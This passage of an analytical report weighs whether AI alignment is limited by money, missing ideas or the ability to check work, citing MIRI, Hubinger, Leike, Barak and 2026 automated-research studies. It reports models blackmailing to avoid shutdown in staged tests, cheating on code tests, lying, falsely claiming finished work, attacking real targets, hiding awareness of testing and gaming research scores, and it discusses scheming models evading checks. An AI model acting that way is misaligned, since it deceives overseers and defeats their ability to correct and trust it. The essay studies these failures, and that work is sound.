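The history of steam engines is less one-sided. Dearnaley concedes that a whole category of precautions may depend on a science nobody has developed, as good boiler safety depended on thermodynamics. But engineers fitted safety valves long before physicists had finished working out thermodynamics, and improved the valves as they learned from boiler explosions. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, also from the book's supplement, says early submarines matured in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineering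 usually works like this, but deny that humanity could survive the AI equivalent of a boiler explosion. So whether layers of precautions are enough depends on how much developers can learn from failures they survive, which is the same disagreement Marks describes.

### A few people over a long time

MIRI could "easily see it taking multiple generations of researchers" to align superintelligence. As an earlier section describes, Soares argues that some work can't be hurried and that researchers with their own ideas don't speed each other up. MIRI adds that a well-funded crash program would have an organisational problem, because it would attract people with strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their own proposals, even to themselves. Its leaders would need to be able to recognise a fatal flaw in a proposal, and be free to reject every proposal at first if all of them were bad. MIRI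 thinks too few experts can recognise such flaws, so it wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares also see hope in engineering people to be better at having new ideas.

The historical record supports the "a few people" part of the claim better than the "over a long time" part. Frisch and Peierls made the atomic bomb look practical with one calculation, about a year after the discovery of fission. Shor found a way to correct errors in quantum computers a year after his factoring algorithm gave people a strong reason to want such computers. In 2026 AI systems found connections between known ideas in mathematics within days. Other ideas, such as a proof that settles P versus NP, are still missing after more than 50 years.

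In the quick cases, physicists and mathematicians could soon tell whether the new idea was right, an advantage that alignment lacks. MIRI's worry about recognising a good proposal is therefore stronger than its claim about generations, and it would remain if AI systems produced the proposals.

### Two decades without an agreed breakthrough

MIRI cites its two decades of work on the problem to support its pessimism. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book's supplement, as quoted in the same review, that scientists have made only a small amount of progress in 70 years on understanding intelligence and how to craft it.

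Whether alignment has had a breakthrough depends on what counts as one. Training on human ratings may qualify, since it changed how models behave and the leading developers use it. If a breakthrough has to be a method that most researchers trust for systems smarter than their overseers, there hasn't been one. But choosing this stricter standard already assumes that today's methods won't carry over to such systems, so the lack of a breakthrough by that standard isn't separate evidence that they won't.

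The two decades also contain less work than their length suggests. If the number of alignment researchers has grown by 25 percent a year since 2001, for example, two-thirds of the work was done in the last five years and only a tenth in the first 15. If the total so far is 10,000 person-years, near the middle of Dearnaley's range, an average of about 70 people worked on alignment during those first 15 years.

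A field that small would probably have had no breakthrough even if it needed only more work. For comparison, with their old half-life of 117 years, about 89 percent of famous mathematical conjectures would still be unsolved after 20 years, and many of them had more people working on them.

A field's own members can also misjudge its progress badly. According to the review, the economist Robin Hanson once asked AI researchers at a conference how far their field had come toward human-level ability in 20 years. They said 5 to 10 percent of the way, and Hanson inferred that at least a century remained. Most neural network researchers went to a different conference, and their progress was speeding up. Hanson's estimate may have been about right for the approach he asked about, but other approaches then overtook it. MIRI could similarly be right that its own approach needs decades but wrong about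 alignment as a whole.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from AI's past. In a comment on Hubinger's essay, he recalls BACON, an early program that looked for patterns in scientific data. One of its makers, Herbert Simon, suggested that a five-hour run was worth up to one scientific lifetime. The writer Douglas Hofstadter would have put it at one millionth of a lifetime. Yudkowsky thinks today's alignment researchers are making Simon's mistake.

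### Hubinger's intermediate position

Yudkowsky was responding to Hubinger's remark about Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. Hubinger thought it was a close call whether he would prefer what the model would want after thinking its values through at length or what an average person would want after doing the same. When asked how much of the distance to such human values the model had covered, Yudkowsky answered "not more than one millionth". He suspects that the model's good character is a performance, and that nothing underneath would want what people want if it had more options. Neither man offers a measurement, and Hubinger says his answer depends on the details of the thought experiment.

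Hubinger thinks well of current models, but he thinks alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo program. He doubts that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close. He reasons that developers have so far met only easy versions of the problems that made people expect alignment to be hard.

He divides those problems in two. He uses *outer alignment* to mean overseeing systems smarter than the overseer. When he wrote in November 2025, people could still check a model's work by reading it, though long records made this slow. Success at that stage is no evidence about what happens once people can no longer check the work this way.

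*Inner alignment* means making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. In early 2024, Hubinger set out three ways this could go wrong, and his later essay compares them with experience since then.

| What could go wrong | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | What had happened by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned agent | 5–10% | Much larger models had not shown it, and he lowered the chance to 1–5% |
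| Reward training brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | It had happened, in forms that were easy to detect |
| Reward training on long real-world tasks creates an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Developers had done little training of this kind |

Hubinger gives no combined figure. With the first of his numbers updated, and if the three were independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe would be 29 to 39 percent. That is well below MIRI's 90 percent, but very high for a technology that companies are already building.

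A language model can imitate many kinds of character, and reward training favours those that do well on the tasks. The misaligned characters seen so far have been easy to catch because they are crude. Hubinger thinks their misbehaviour, such as blackmail in staged tests, comes mainly from fiction about AI. Their bad intentions also often appeared in the models' visible reasoning. A more capable model could instead predict how a real superintelligence would behave and imitate that. A misaligned character of this kind could be much better at hiding its misalignment.

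Adrià replies that a model has no text by a real superintelligence to imitate, so the result would more likely be incoherent than cunning. In the July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets, but the attacks were visible in the record, so the test doesn't settle this question.

Hubinger most fears the power-seeking agents that training on long real-world tasks could produce. He wants to study them before they appear, using *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately make misaligned. Because the researchers know what is wrong with such a model, they can tell whether a method detects or fixes the problem. He also wants better tools for examining a model's internal workings, and safeguards that would limit the damage if alignment failed.

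The most demanding item on his list is a training process that developers can trust even when they can't check the result. That requires predicting from a model's training how it will behave in new situations, which is close to the theory MIRI says is missing. Hubinger expects experiments on model organisms to help build it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that these experiments still use systems too weak to be dangerous.

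Researchers can partly test who is right by using results from smaller models to predict how larger ones will behave, and publishing the predictions before testing the larger models. Repeated success would suggest that money could buy much of the missing understanding. If the predictions kept failing as models grew, the case for a missing idea would be stronger.

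## The argument that alignment progress can be bought

Some alignment researchers think their current methods are working and the field mainly needs to do more with them. They point to how much models improved in 2025 once developers worked on specific kinds of misbehaviour. Two studies from 2026 strengthened their case. In both, AI agents did alignment research for $4 to $22 an hour and got better results than the human researchers.

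### Leike's evidence from 2025

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, published *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, with a subtitle saying that it "increasingly looks solvable". He had been more worried earlier in 2025. Developers had begun to rely heavily on reward training, and some of the first resulting models behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on tests of its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of these models would blackmail people in staged tests to avoid a shutdown. Leike wrote an internal memo about this, which he says "didn't age well".

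He changed his mind mainly because of automated auditing. Researchers give an AI agent a scenario, such as a shutdown that the model being tested can prevent only by harming people. The agent tries to get that model to misbehave, and a separate model grades the result. On this measure, Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

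Anthropic's staff used fairly ordinary methods to stop the blackmail and similar behaviour. They wrote examples for the model to imitate, practice situations in which to reward it, and artificial data for the system that assigns the rewards. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, this misbehaviour fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests. If this case is typical, much of alignment is limited by resources, because developers can fix a fault they have identified by paying for training data.

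A model might also score well because it recognises that it is being audited. Anthropic estimated this effect for Opus 4.5 by examining the model's internal workings. It also found and removed a dataset that was making the model suspicious of tests. The finished model was less suspicious and better behaved, so Leike thinks awareness of testing explains only a small part of the progress. He says he can't speak for other companies' models.

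The audits cover only misbehaviour that someone has thought to look for. Six months after Leike's essay, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets in AISI's hacking test. Earlier models had almost never resorted to blackmail in staged tests, but those results gave little warning of the attacks. Leike himself says that developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can understand what today's models produce. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks whose results are a matter of judgment. It made little progress and doesn't really know why.

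His plan is for developers to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust to do it, which should be easier than aligning a superintelligence. The model would then work on that harder problem. The developers could check its work because alignment is their own field. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants. That implies the assistants made a team about 11 to 33 percent more productive, which is useful but far from replacing the researchers.

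Leike argues that if people could work out how to align superintelligence, an automated researcher with human-level ability could too. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how long either would take.

### Barak's case for repeated experiments

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, also thinks that progress will come from many rounds of experiments. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he rejects the view that alignment lacks only one clever idea. He wants ways to turn more computing power into models that are more honest, follow instructions better and are easier to monitor, including when very many of them work together.

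Barak drew his graphs from intuition, as he acknowledges in the title. They show alignment improving as models become more capable, but too slowly for the rising stakes. For example, suppose the chance of a serious failure on any one task halves every year, while the number of tasks people give to models quadruples. The models become safer per task, but the number of serious failures doubles every year.

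Barak is encouraged that alignment kept improving after models began producing more work than people could reliably supervise. Developers can use models to monitor other models because, so far, they have seen little sign of models scheming or colluding. If that changed, he thinks alignment would be hard to measure, let alone improve. His case for spending more therefore depends on present models being fairly honest with their overseers. Hubinger and Yudkowsky do not expect that honesty to last without much better methods.

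Barak and Leike disagree about automating alignment research. Barak expects AI to help with experiments but not to take over the problem. He thinks developers shouldn't wait for automation, because companies will keep giving models increasingly important work in the meantime. The many rounds of experiments he describes also have to happen one after another, so extra staff could save time only by making each round shorter.

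In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out that deep learning had advanced almost entirely by experiment, often through crude tricks. One of the most successful was to add a layer's input to its output, which made very deep networks easier to train. He expected alignment to progress in the same way and wanted billion-dollar projects to work on it, when the field had perhaps 300 full-time researchers. But deep learning researchers could test a trick by training a network with and without it and counting the mistakes, so the comparison is strongest for the parts of alignment where success can be measured in a similar way.

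Some people became much more optimistic in the same period. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. The next month, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment made no further progress. Both opinions are informed, but they are mostly based on the behaviour of the same models that Leike and Barak discuss, so they add little independent evidence.

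### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026, Anthropic published a test of part of Leike's plan. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open alignment problem. The problem, called *weak-to-strong supervision*, imitates people supervising a system smarter than themselves by using a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. In the main task, a model sees two chatbot answers and picks the better one. The teacher labels many such pairs, some of them wrongly, and the student trains on the labels. Ideally, the student learns to recognize the better answer without copying the teacher's mistakes.

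The researchers measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better answer 60 percent of the time and a student trained on correct labels does so 80 percent of the time. A student that reaches 65 percent after learning from the teacher has a PGR of 0.25, and one that reaches 79.4 percent has a PGR of 0.97.

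Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents then started with the code for those methods, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored their attempts. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing and model charges, or $22 per agent-hour.

The human effort was probably worth about as much as the agents cost. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in a later study. The agents supplied about seven times as many hours for a similar sum. Nobody tested what people could do in 800 hours, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from extra effort and how much from better researchers. Either way, a funder can now buy much more of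 this work for the same money.

One of the agents' methods uses the fact that the student represents similar examples in similar ways before it sees any labels. The method favours examples that the teacher labelled the same way as similar ones, and trains the student on the half that best meets this test. It reached a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", but found most of the agents' other ideas simple and intuitive. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

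The score of 0.97 is somewhat inflated because the agents could submit unlimited attempts, and some of the best ones were probably lucky. The researchers therefore tested two of the methods on new tasks, which involved judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was about double the human result. The other method, which relied on the student's own first guesses, scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where those guesses were much less accurate.

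Anthropic also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using its normal training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method corrects the teacher's labels by comparing them with the student's own preferences, and Sonnet 4's preferences between the answers were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect that they measured those preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. One test of one method on one commercial model is weak evidence that such methods can't transfer, but it shows that a method can score almost perfectly on small models and barely improve a large one.

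Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. Weak-to-strong supervision is an *outcome-gradable task*, meaning a computer can score the result against an agreed measure. The researchers could calculate a PGR only because they had the correct labels, which nobody would have when supervising a system that knows more than any person.

### Ten failures in small models

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August, dealt with misbehaviour more directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten common faults in small open models with two to seven billion parameters. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing each one with about half an hour of computing time, and sharing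 the results. They could not use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

On each benchmark, or standard test, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untreated model's result and a perfect one. For each fault, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closes 80, 50 and 20 percent of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43 percent, but one that closes 80, 50 and 0 percent scores zero. The table gives the score of the best method for each fault.

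| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | writes differently about people because of their group | 60% |
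| Privacy violation | reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | does harm or acts covertly to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | gives up a correct answer to agree with the user | 26% |

The methods also worked beyond the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. For all ten faults, the top method improved results on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters. The treated models behaved better in nearly all the open-ended audits, in which another AI invented new situations to test them.

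This breadth depended on people choosing several benchmarks for each fault. In a separate experiment, three teams of agents each tried to improve a single jailbreak benchmark. All three succeeded, but their winning methods changed the average score on unseen benchmarks by at most 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale.

The treatment may have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But their tests were so small that only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points counted. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but it is unlikely to explain all ten.

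For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67 percent of the gap, compared with 10 percent for the best human proposal. Every human proposal for reward hacking and social bias scored zero.

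The comparison was uneven because the agents saw their scores and tried again, usually more than 150 times, while people wrote at most seven proposals for any one fault and could not revise them. The scoring also disadvantaged first attempts, because a proposal that failed on one benchmark got no credit for the others. Chen and colleagues therefore see the results as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find.

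Revision seems to have mattered more than originality, at least for deception. The best human proposal and the best agent method shared the main idea of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it does without it. The agents' version closed 82 percent of the gap and differed mainly in its refinements. We would expect this if resources were the limit, since the idea was already available and the gains came from testing versions of it. This kind of testing is now cheap, since five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost at most $960 in model charges.

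Some agents in both studies gamed the scoring, and the researchers excluded those entries from their results.

### Agents with the same ideas

If an alignment problem does need a new idea, the value of extra agents depends on whether they try different things. In the April study, they did so only when people gave them different starting points. Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Nine agents run without directions soon settled on a few approaches, mainly training a model on its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human score, a little below 0.69, but they progressed more slowly than the directed agents and never caught up.

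Wen and colleagues found during development that agents did worse with more detailed guidance. Performance fell when agents had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps. It also fell sharply when they started from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance, because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice.

The August study found no benefit from human directions either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from a researcher's proposal with 30 that started without one, and the scores were similar. They also set up teams of five agents and gave each agent a different human proposal for preventing jailbreaks. At first, these teams tried the equivalent of almost four types of method, compared with about three for teams that shared one proposal. The difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and in the second half of the runs every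 team was using little more than one type. Across the whole study, agents used the same basic method in 98 percent of their attempts on sycophancy and 95 percent of those on power seeking.

The two studies differ in their tasks and in how specific the directions were, so it isn't clear why human guidance helped in only one of them. The August agents also began with a survey of published methods, which may have given them most of what a human proposal could offer.

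Convergence is sometimes reasonable, because agents should abandon approaches that work less well. In August, teams that explored more widely did not get higher scores. But making agents explore more widely sometimes helps. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge rated as surprising, the best score on sycophancy rose from 23 to 34 percent, while the score on power seeking stayed at 41 percent. In the open-ended audits, the surprising method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

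A reader who replied to Leike's essay argues that human science corrects many of its errors because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and adding more copies would then make a wrong result look better supported.

Neither study compared teams of different sizes, so neither gives an estimate of λ, the exponent that describes the return to extra researchers. There are some signs of diminishing returns to time. In August, 12 agents spent a week trying to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. They found their best method, which scored 39 percent, after about three days. None of their 112 attempts in the remaining 80 hours produced a better acceptable method. Some rejected methods scored higher, but they made the model refuse more harmless requests.

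### A commercial model, and work since August

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a commercial model, with more success than in April. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect audit score. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72 percent.

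That is the best evidence so far that automated research can help with a model people use. But the 65 percent comes from the same audit that Sonnet 5 was optimizing the model's score on, and the audit covers only ten kinds of misbehaviour. The early version had also already received some alignment training. The result doesn't mean that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's work, much of which may address problems that the audit doesn't measure.

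Chen and colleagues later made their claims more modest. They dropped the word "reliably" from the paper's title, which is now *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and the abstract now says that the methods "largely" preserve a model's general abilities. Both studies came from Anthropic, which sells the models used as researchers. Both teams released their code, but no outside group appears to have replicated either result by early December 2026.

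The closest follow-up, *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026), studies a different stage of research: how people and agents create benchmarks together. It finds that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. This is compatible with the August result that human ideas didn't help, because the agents in that study already had their benchmarks and needed only a method for improving the scores.

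Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, draws the same line. He expects agents to take over designing and running alignment experiments soon, since this needs much the same skills as research on making AI more capable, which companies are already automating. He groups choosing what to measure with conceptual research, which is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. In those terms, the 2026 studies show that money can buy faster progress toward a chosen score, at least in small models. People still chose the scores, and neither study tested whether agents could have.

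## Whether the real limit is checking the work

AI agents can now do alignment research for a few dollars an hour when a computer can score the results, but much of the field's work can't be scored this way. Some researchers therefore think alignment will be *evaluation-limited* rather than limited by ideas or labour, meaning that people and machines can produce candidate solutions faster than anyone can tell whether they are right.

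If the real limit is checking the work, extra researchers add little. Suppose one proposal in 20 is sound, and reviewers accept 90 percent of the sound proposals and 20 percent of the unsound ones. Then only 19 percent of the accepted proposals are sound, and doubling the number of proposals doesn't change that share. If better reviewers accepted only 2 percent of the unsound ones, the share would rise to 70 percent.

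### Carlsmith's division

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. For some work, researchers only need to see whether a single score went up. In what he calls normal science, which includes biology, physics and mathematics, experiments or proofs eventually settle most arguments, and experts have often come to agree. *Conceptual research* is work that experiments and proofs can't readily check, so people can only evaluate it by thinking about it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have come to agree much less often.

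An idea can be original and still fall outside this last group. Carlsmith does not count relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a major conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions and follow its mathematics.

Alignment involves all three kinds of work. Agents can improve a model's score on a test of deception, and researchers can run experiments to find out why the training worked. But researchers may have to rely on argument to decide whether the result applies to a much more capable model.

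Carlsmith wants to use the first two kinds of research to help automate the third. Like Leike, he first wants an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Agents would begin with experiments, many of which would test ways to check AI work. People would then use the best methods to decide how far to trust the agents on conceptual questions.

People can check work by examining the result or the process that produced it. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because an ordinary suspect would have struggled to invent it. The same alibi would be weaker evidence coming from a superintelligent suspect, who could have invented it.

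Experiments can show how much to rely on the process. Suppose researchers can mark physics problems of difficulty one and two, but not three. They could train a model on level one and test it on level two, which would give some evidence about how it would do on level three. This doesn't work on a model that is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals of its own, because it could do well on the problems people can mark and badly on the rest.

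Carlsmith takes some comfort in companies facing the same difficulty elsewhere. They can't automate biology or their own AI research without learning to judge the results, so a lot of money will go into the problem. But a mistake in a safety argument could let a dangerous system out, which is worse than the failed training run that usually follows a mistake in ordinary AI research. Companies may also automate AI research first and biology much later, when little time remains for alignment.

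### Judgement in ordinary science

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that ordinary science also depends on judgement. In biology, he argued, some people can work out what is going on from indirect evidence. They then keep collecting more direct evidence until everyone else has to accept their conclusion, as happened with plate tectonics. He argued that philosophers have no such way to settle an argument, so bad ideas survive, and people who hold them get promoted and hire others like themselves. Byrnes would replace Carlsmith's categories with a single scale of how easy progress is to verify.

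Another reader gave an example of the judgement involved. Published figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal range from about one millisecond to about ten, and repeating the experiments would produce the same conflicting numbers. The reader thinks the shorter figure is the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells, which somebody mistook for reabsorption. Carlsmith replied that once someone suggests this explanation, an experiment can probably test it.

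His answer covers only the mistakes somebody points out. When an AI reviewer says a paper has missed something, people can look at what it names, but they have no comparable check when it says nothing is missing. The same reader had found that language models sometimes approved a confused argument, apparently to please its author.

Byrnes's account also suggests that enlarging the alignment field might mostly add people who are confidently wrong, because people can't easily tell which researchers have good judgement where decisive evidence is rare. MIRI has the same worry about a crash program.

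### Honest mistakes that nobody notices

Checking could fail even if no AI system tries to deceive anyone. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps align the next. At every step, people and agents combine their research into an estimate of the chance that the new model is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers put the model to work, and it helps assess its successor.

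The plan could fail because the first agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model. In the second case, the developers would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and ask what happens if the research looks convincing but is wrong.

They are most concerned with tasks on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. Some tasks have no exact standard but are still easy to judge, such as telling whether a photograph shows a bus. Nineteenth-century physicists, however, wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Later experiments and Einstein's theory corrected them, and the delay did little harm. But developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

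One such task is deciding what a test result means. Nobody can safely give a very capable model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much the substitute shows about the real case.

Alignment work is also hard to check when results share a weakness. Suppose researchers initially think a new model has a 50 percent chance of scheming, then get ten favourable results, each twice as likely from an honest model as from a schemer. If the results are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten rest on a false assumption, in which case a schemer would have produced the same results as an honest model. The chance of scheming is then about 9 percent, and ten more results of the same kind would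 hardly reduce it. Researchers who treated the results as independent would be far too confident, even though each individual result could be correct.

People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to catch when AI does the research. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that few people would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Agents also produce far more work than people can read carefully, and their solutions may eventually depend on arguments that nobody can follow.

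Current models do mislead people about hard tasks. When testers set impossible coding problems in the first half of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and in 29 percent of attempts GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. The testers could catch this easily because they knew no honest solution existed. Nobody has measured how often agents would get a subtle judgement wrong without anyone noticing, and these figures do little to help estimate it.

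The paper warns about one plan for solving alignment, but Geoffrey Irving, one of its four authors, is not pessimistic about the problem itself. In an August 2026 debate, published by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving strongly disagreed.

Whether checking is a separate kind of limit is also debatable. Sometimes people know how to check a solution and lack only the time or money, as with HIV vaccine trials that need thousands of volunteers. More reviewers would help alignment if the present ones are overworked, but not if all reviewers miss the same errors. In that case, the field lacks an idea about how to check. Finding one could speed up alignment more than most discoveries would, because cheap AI labour is already available to apply it.

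### Institutions, and a problem with no clear edges

The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that institutions are the main limit on alignment research, and that structural barriers are a bigger obstacle than any lack of intelligence. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to 12 months, because they assume the research will speed up in step with the dangers as AI becomes more capable. The paper disputes this assumption, arguing that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity.

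Apollo offers some support for the idea that checking is the real limit, since NASA took about two years to accept lunar orbit rendezvous. If agents found a good alignment method halfway through a six-month period, a company that took as long as NASA to decide would adopt it far too late. But institutions can move faster in an emergency, as Los Alamos did when it reorganised around implosion within weeks.

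The philosophers Friederich and Dung question whether there is a single problem to solve. In the journal *Mind & Language*, they list five assumptions behind talk of "solving alignment" and argue that each may be false:

- A system is either aligned or not, with nothing in between.
- Alignment is a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not people define it, like gold.
- The problem is mainly scientific and technical.
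- People can realistically solve it.
- People can turn it into something clear enough to measure.

They call this the "Manhattan project framing" and worry that it encourages developing AI faster than is responsible. A company can defend building a dangerous system by saying that a large enough project will solve alignment in time.

If this objection is right, asking when alignment will be finished is partly a mistake, because both resource-limited and insight-limited problems need a finish line. A sponsor can always set one, as the Human Genome Project did when it declared success with 8 percent of the genome missing. That gap did little harm in the years before better machines could fill it, but a similar gap in alignment could contain the dangerous cases. The objection still allows for progress on particular tasks, which people can define much more clearly than alignment as a whole.

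### The checklist applied to four parts

The table below scores four parts of alignment on the same five early signs as the historical cases. A score of three or more suggests that resources are the limit. Understanding a model's internals has two rows because looking for warning signs has gone much better than trying to explain everything. The last column is not part of the score.

| Part of alignment | Calculation | Measure | Parts | Small version | Routes | Score | Can people check a solution? |
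|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing measured failures in current models | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 | yes, on the chosen tests |
| Internals: finding warning signs | no | partly | yes | yes | yes | 3.5 | partly, on models with planted faults |
| Internals: a complete account | no | no | no | partly | yes | 1.5 | partly, by predicting behaviour |
| Supervising work people cannot check | no | partly | no | partly | yes | 2 | not directly |
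| Theory of goals and agency | no | no | no | no | partly | 0.5 | its proofs, but not whether they apply |

In the historical cases, the most useful single sign was a calculation from known principles that put the goal within reach. No part of alignment has such a calculation, but measured failures still look limited by resources, because testing a fix takes little time or money. Apollo's engineers managed without a theory of unstable combustion for the same reason. According to Chen and colleagues, the August study of ten faults used a benchmark rather than a fallible person to determine whether a method worked.

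That conclusion is only as reliable as the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are stand-ins for misbehaviour in real use, and that people have to rework them as models improve. They also did not test whether the fixes last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has changed its goals, which fits the split between the second and third rows. For years it tried to explain a model's mechanisms in full by breaking the model into understandable components and describing how they produce its behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that this has proven difficult and that the team now favours work that could help safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason for the change is urgency, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier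 models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes.

Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. The first copy turns the model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state, into a written description. The second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations closely match the originals.

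This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but they became more informative as it went on. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these findings by other methods, which was necessary because a close match doesn't prove that a description is accurate. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in its monitors, but the interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

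Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. As it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where experiments could show whether it was making progress. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda discussed Anthropic's study of a model that recognised when it was being tested, where a simple difference in activations was enough to be useful.

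Some researchers still hope for the complete account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an old image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata presents his argument as a working hypothesis. If it is also true of language models, researchers would have an accepted set of parts, and the third row would score 2.5. They would still have to explain how millions of understandable neurons together produce a decision.

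Supervision scores badly because small-scale tests of it leave out the hard part, as Langley's model aircraft did. The weak-to-strong experiments relied on correct answers that nobody will have for a system that knows more than any person.

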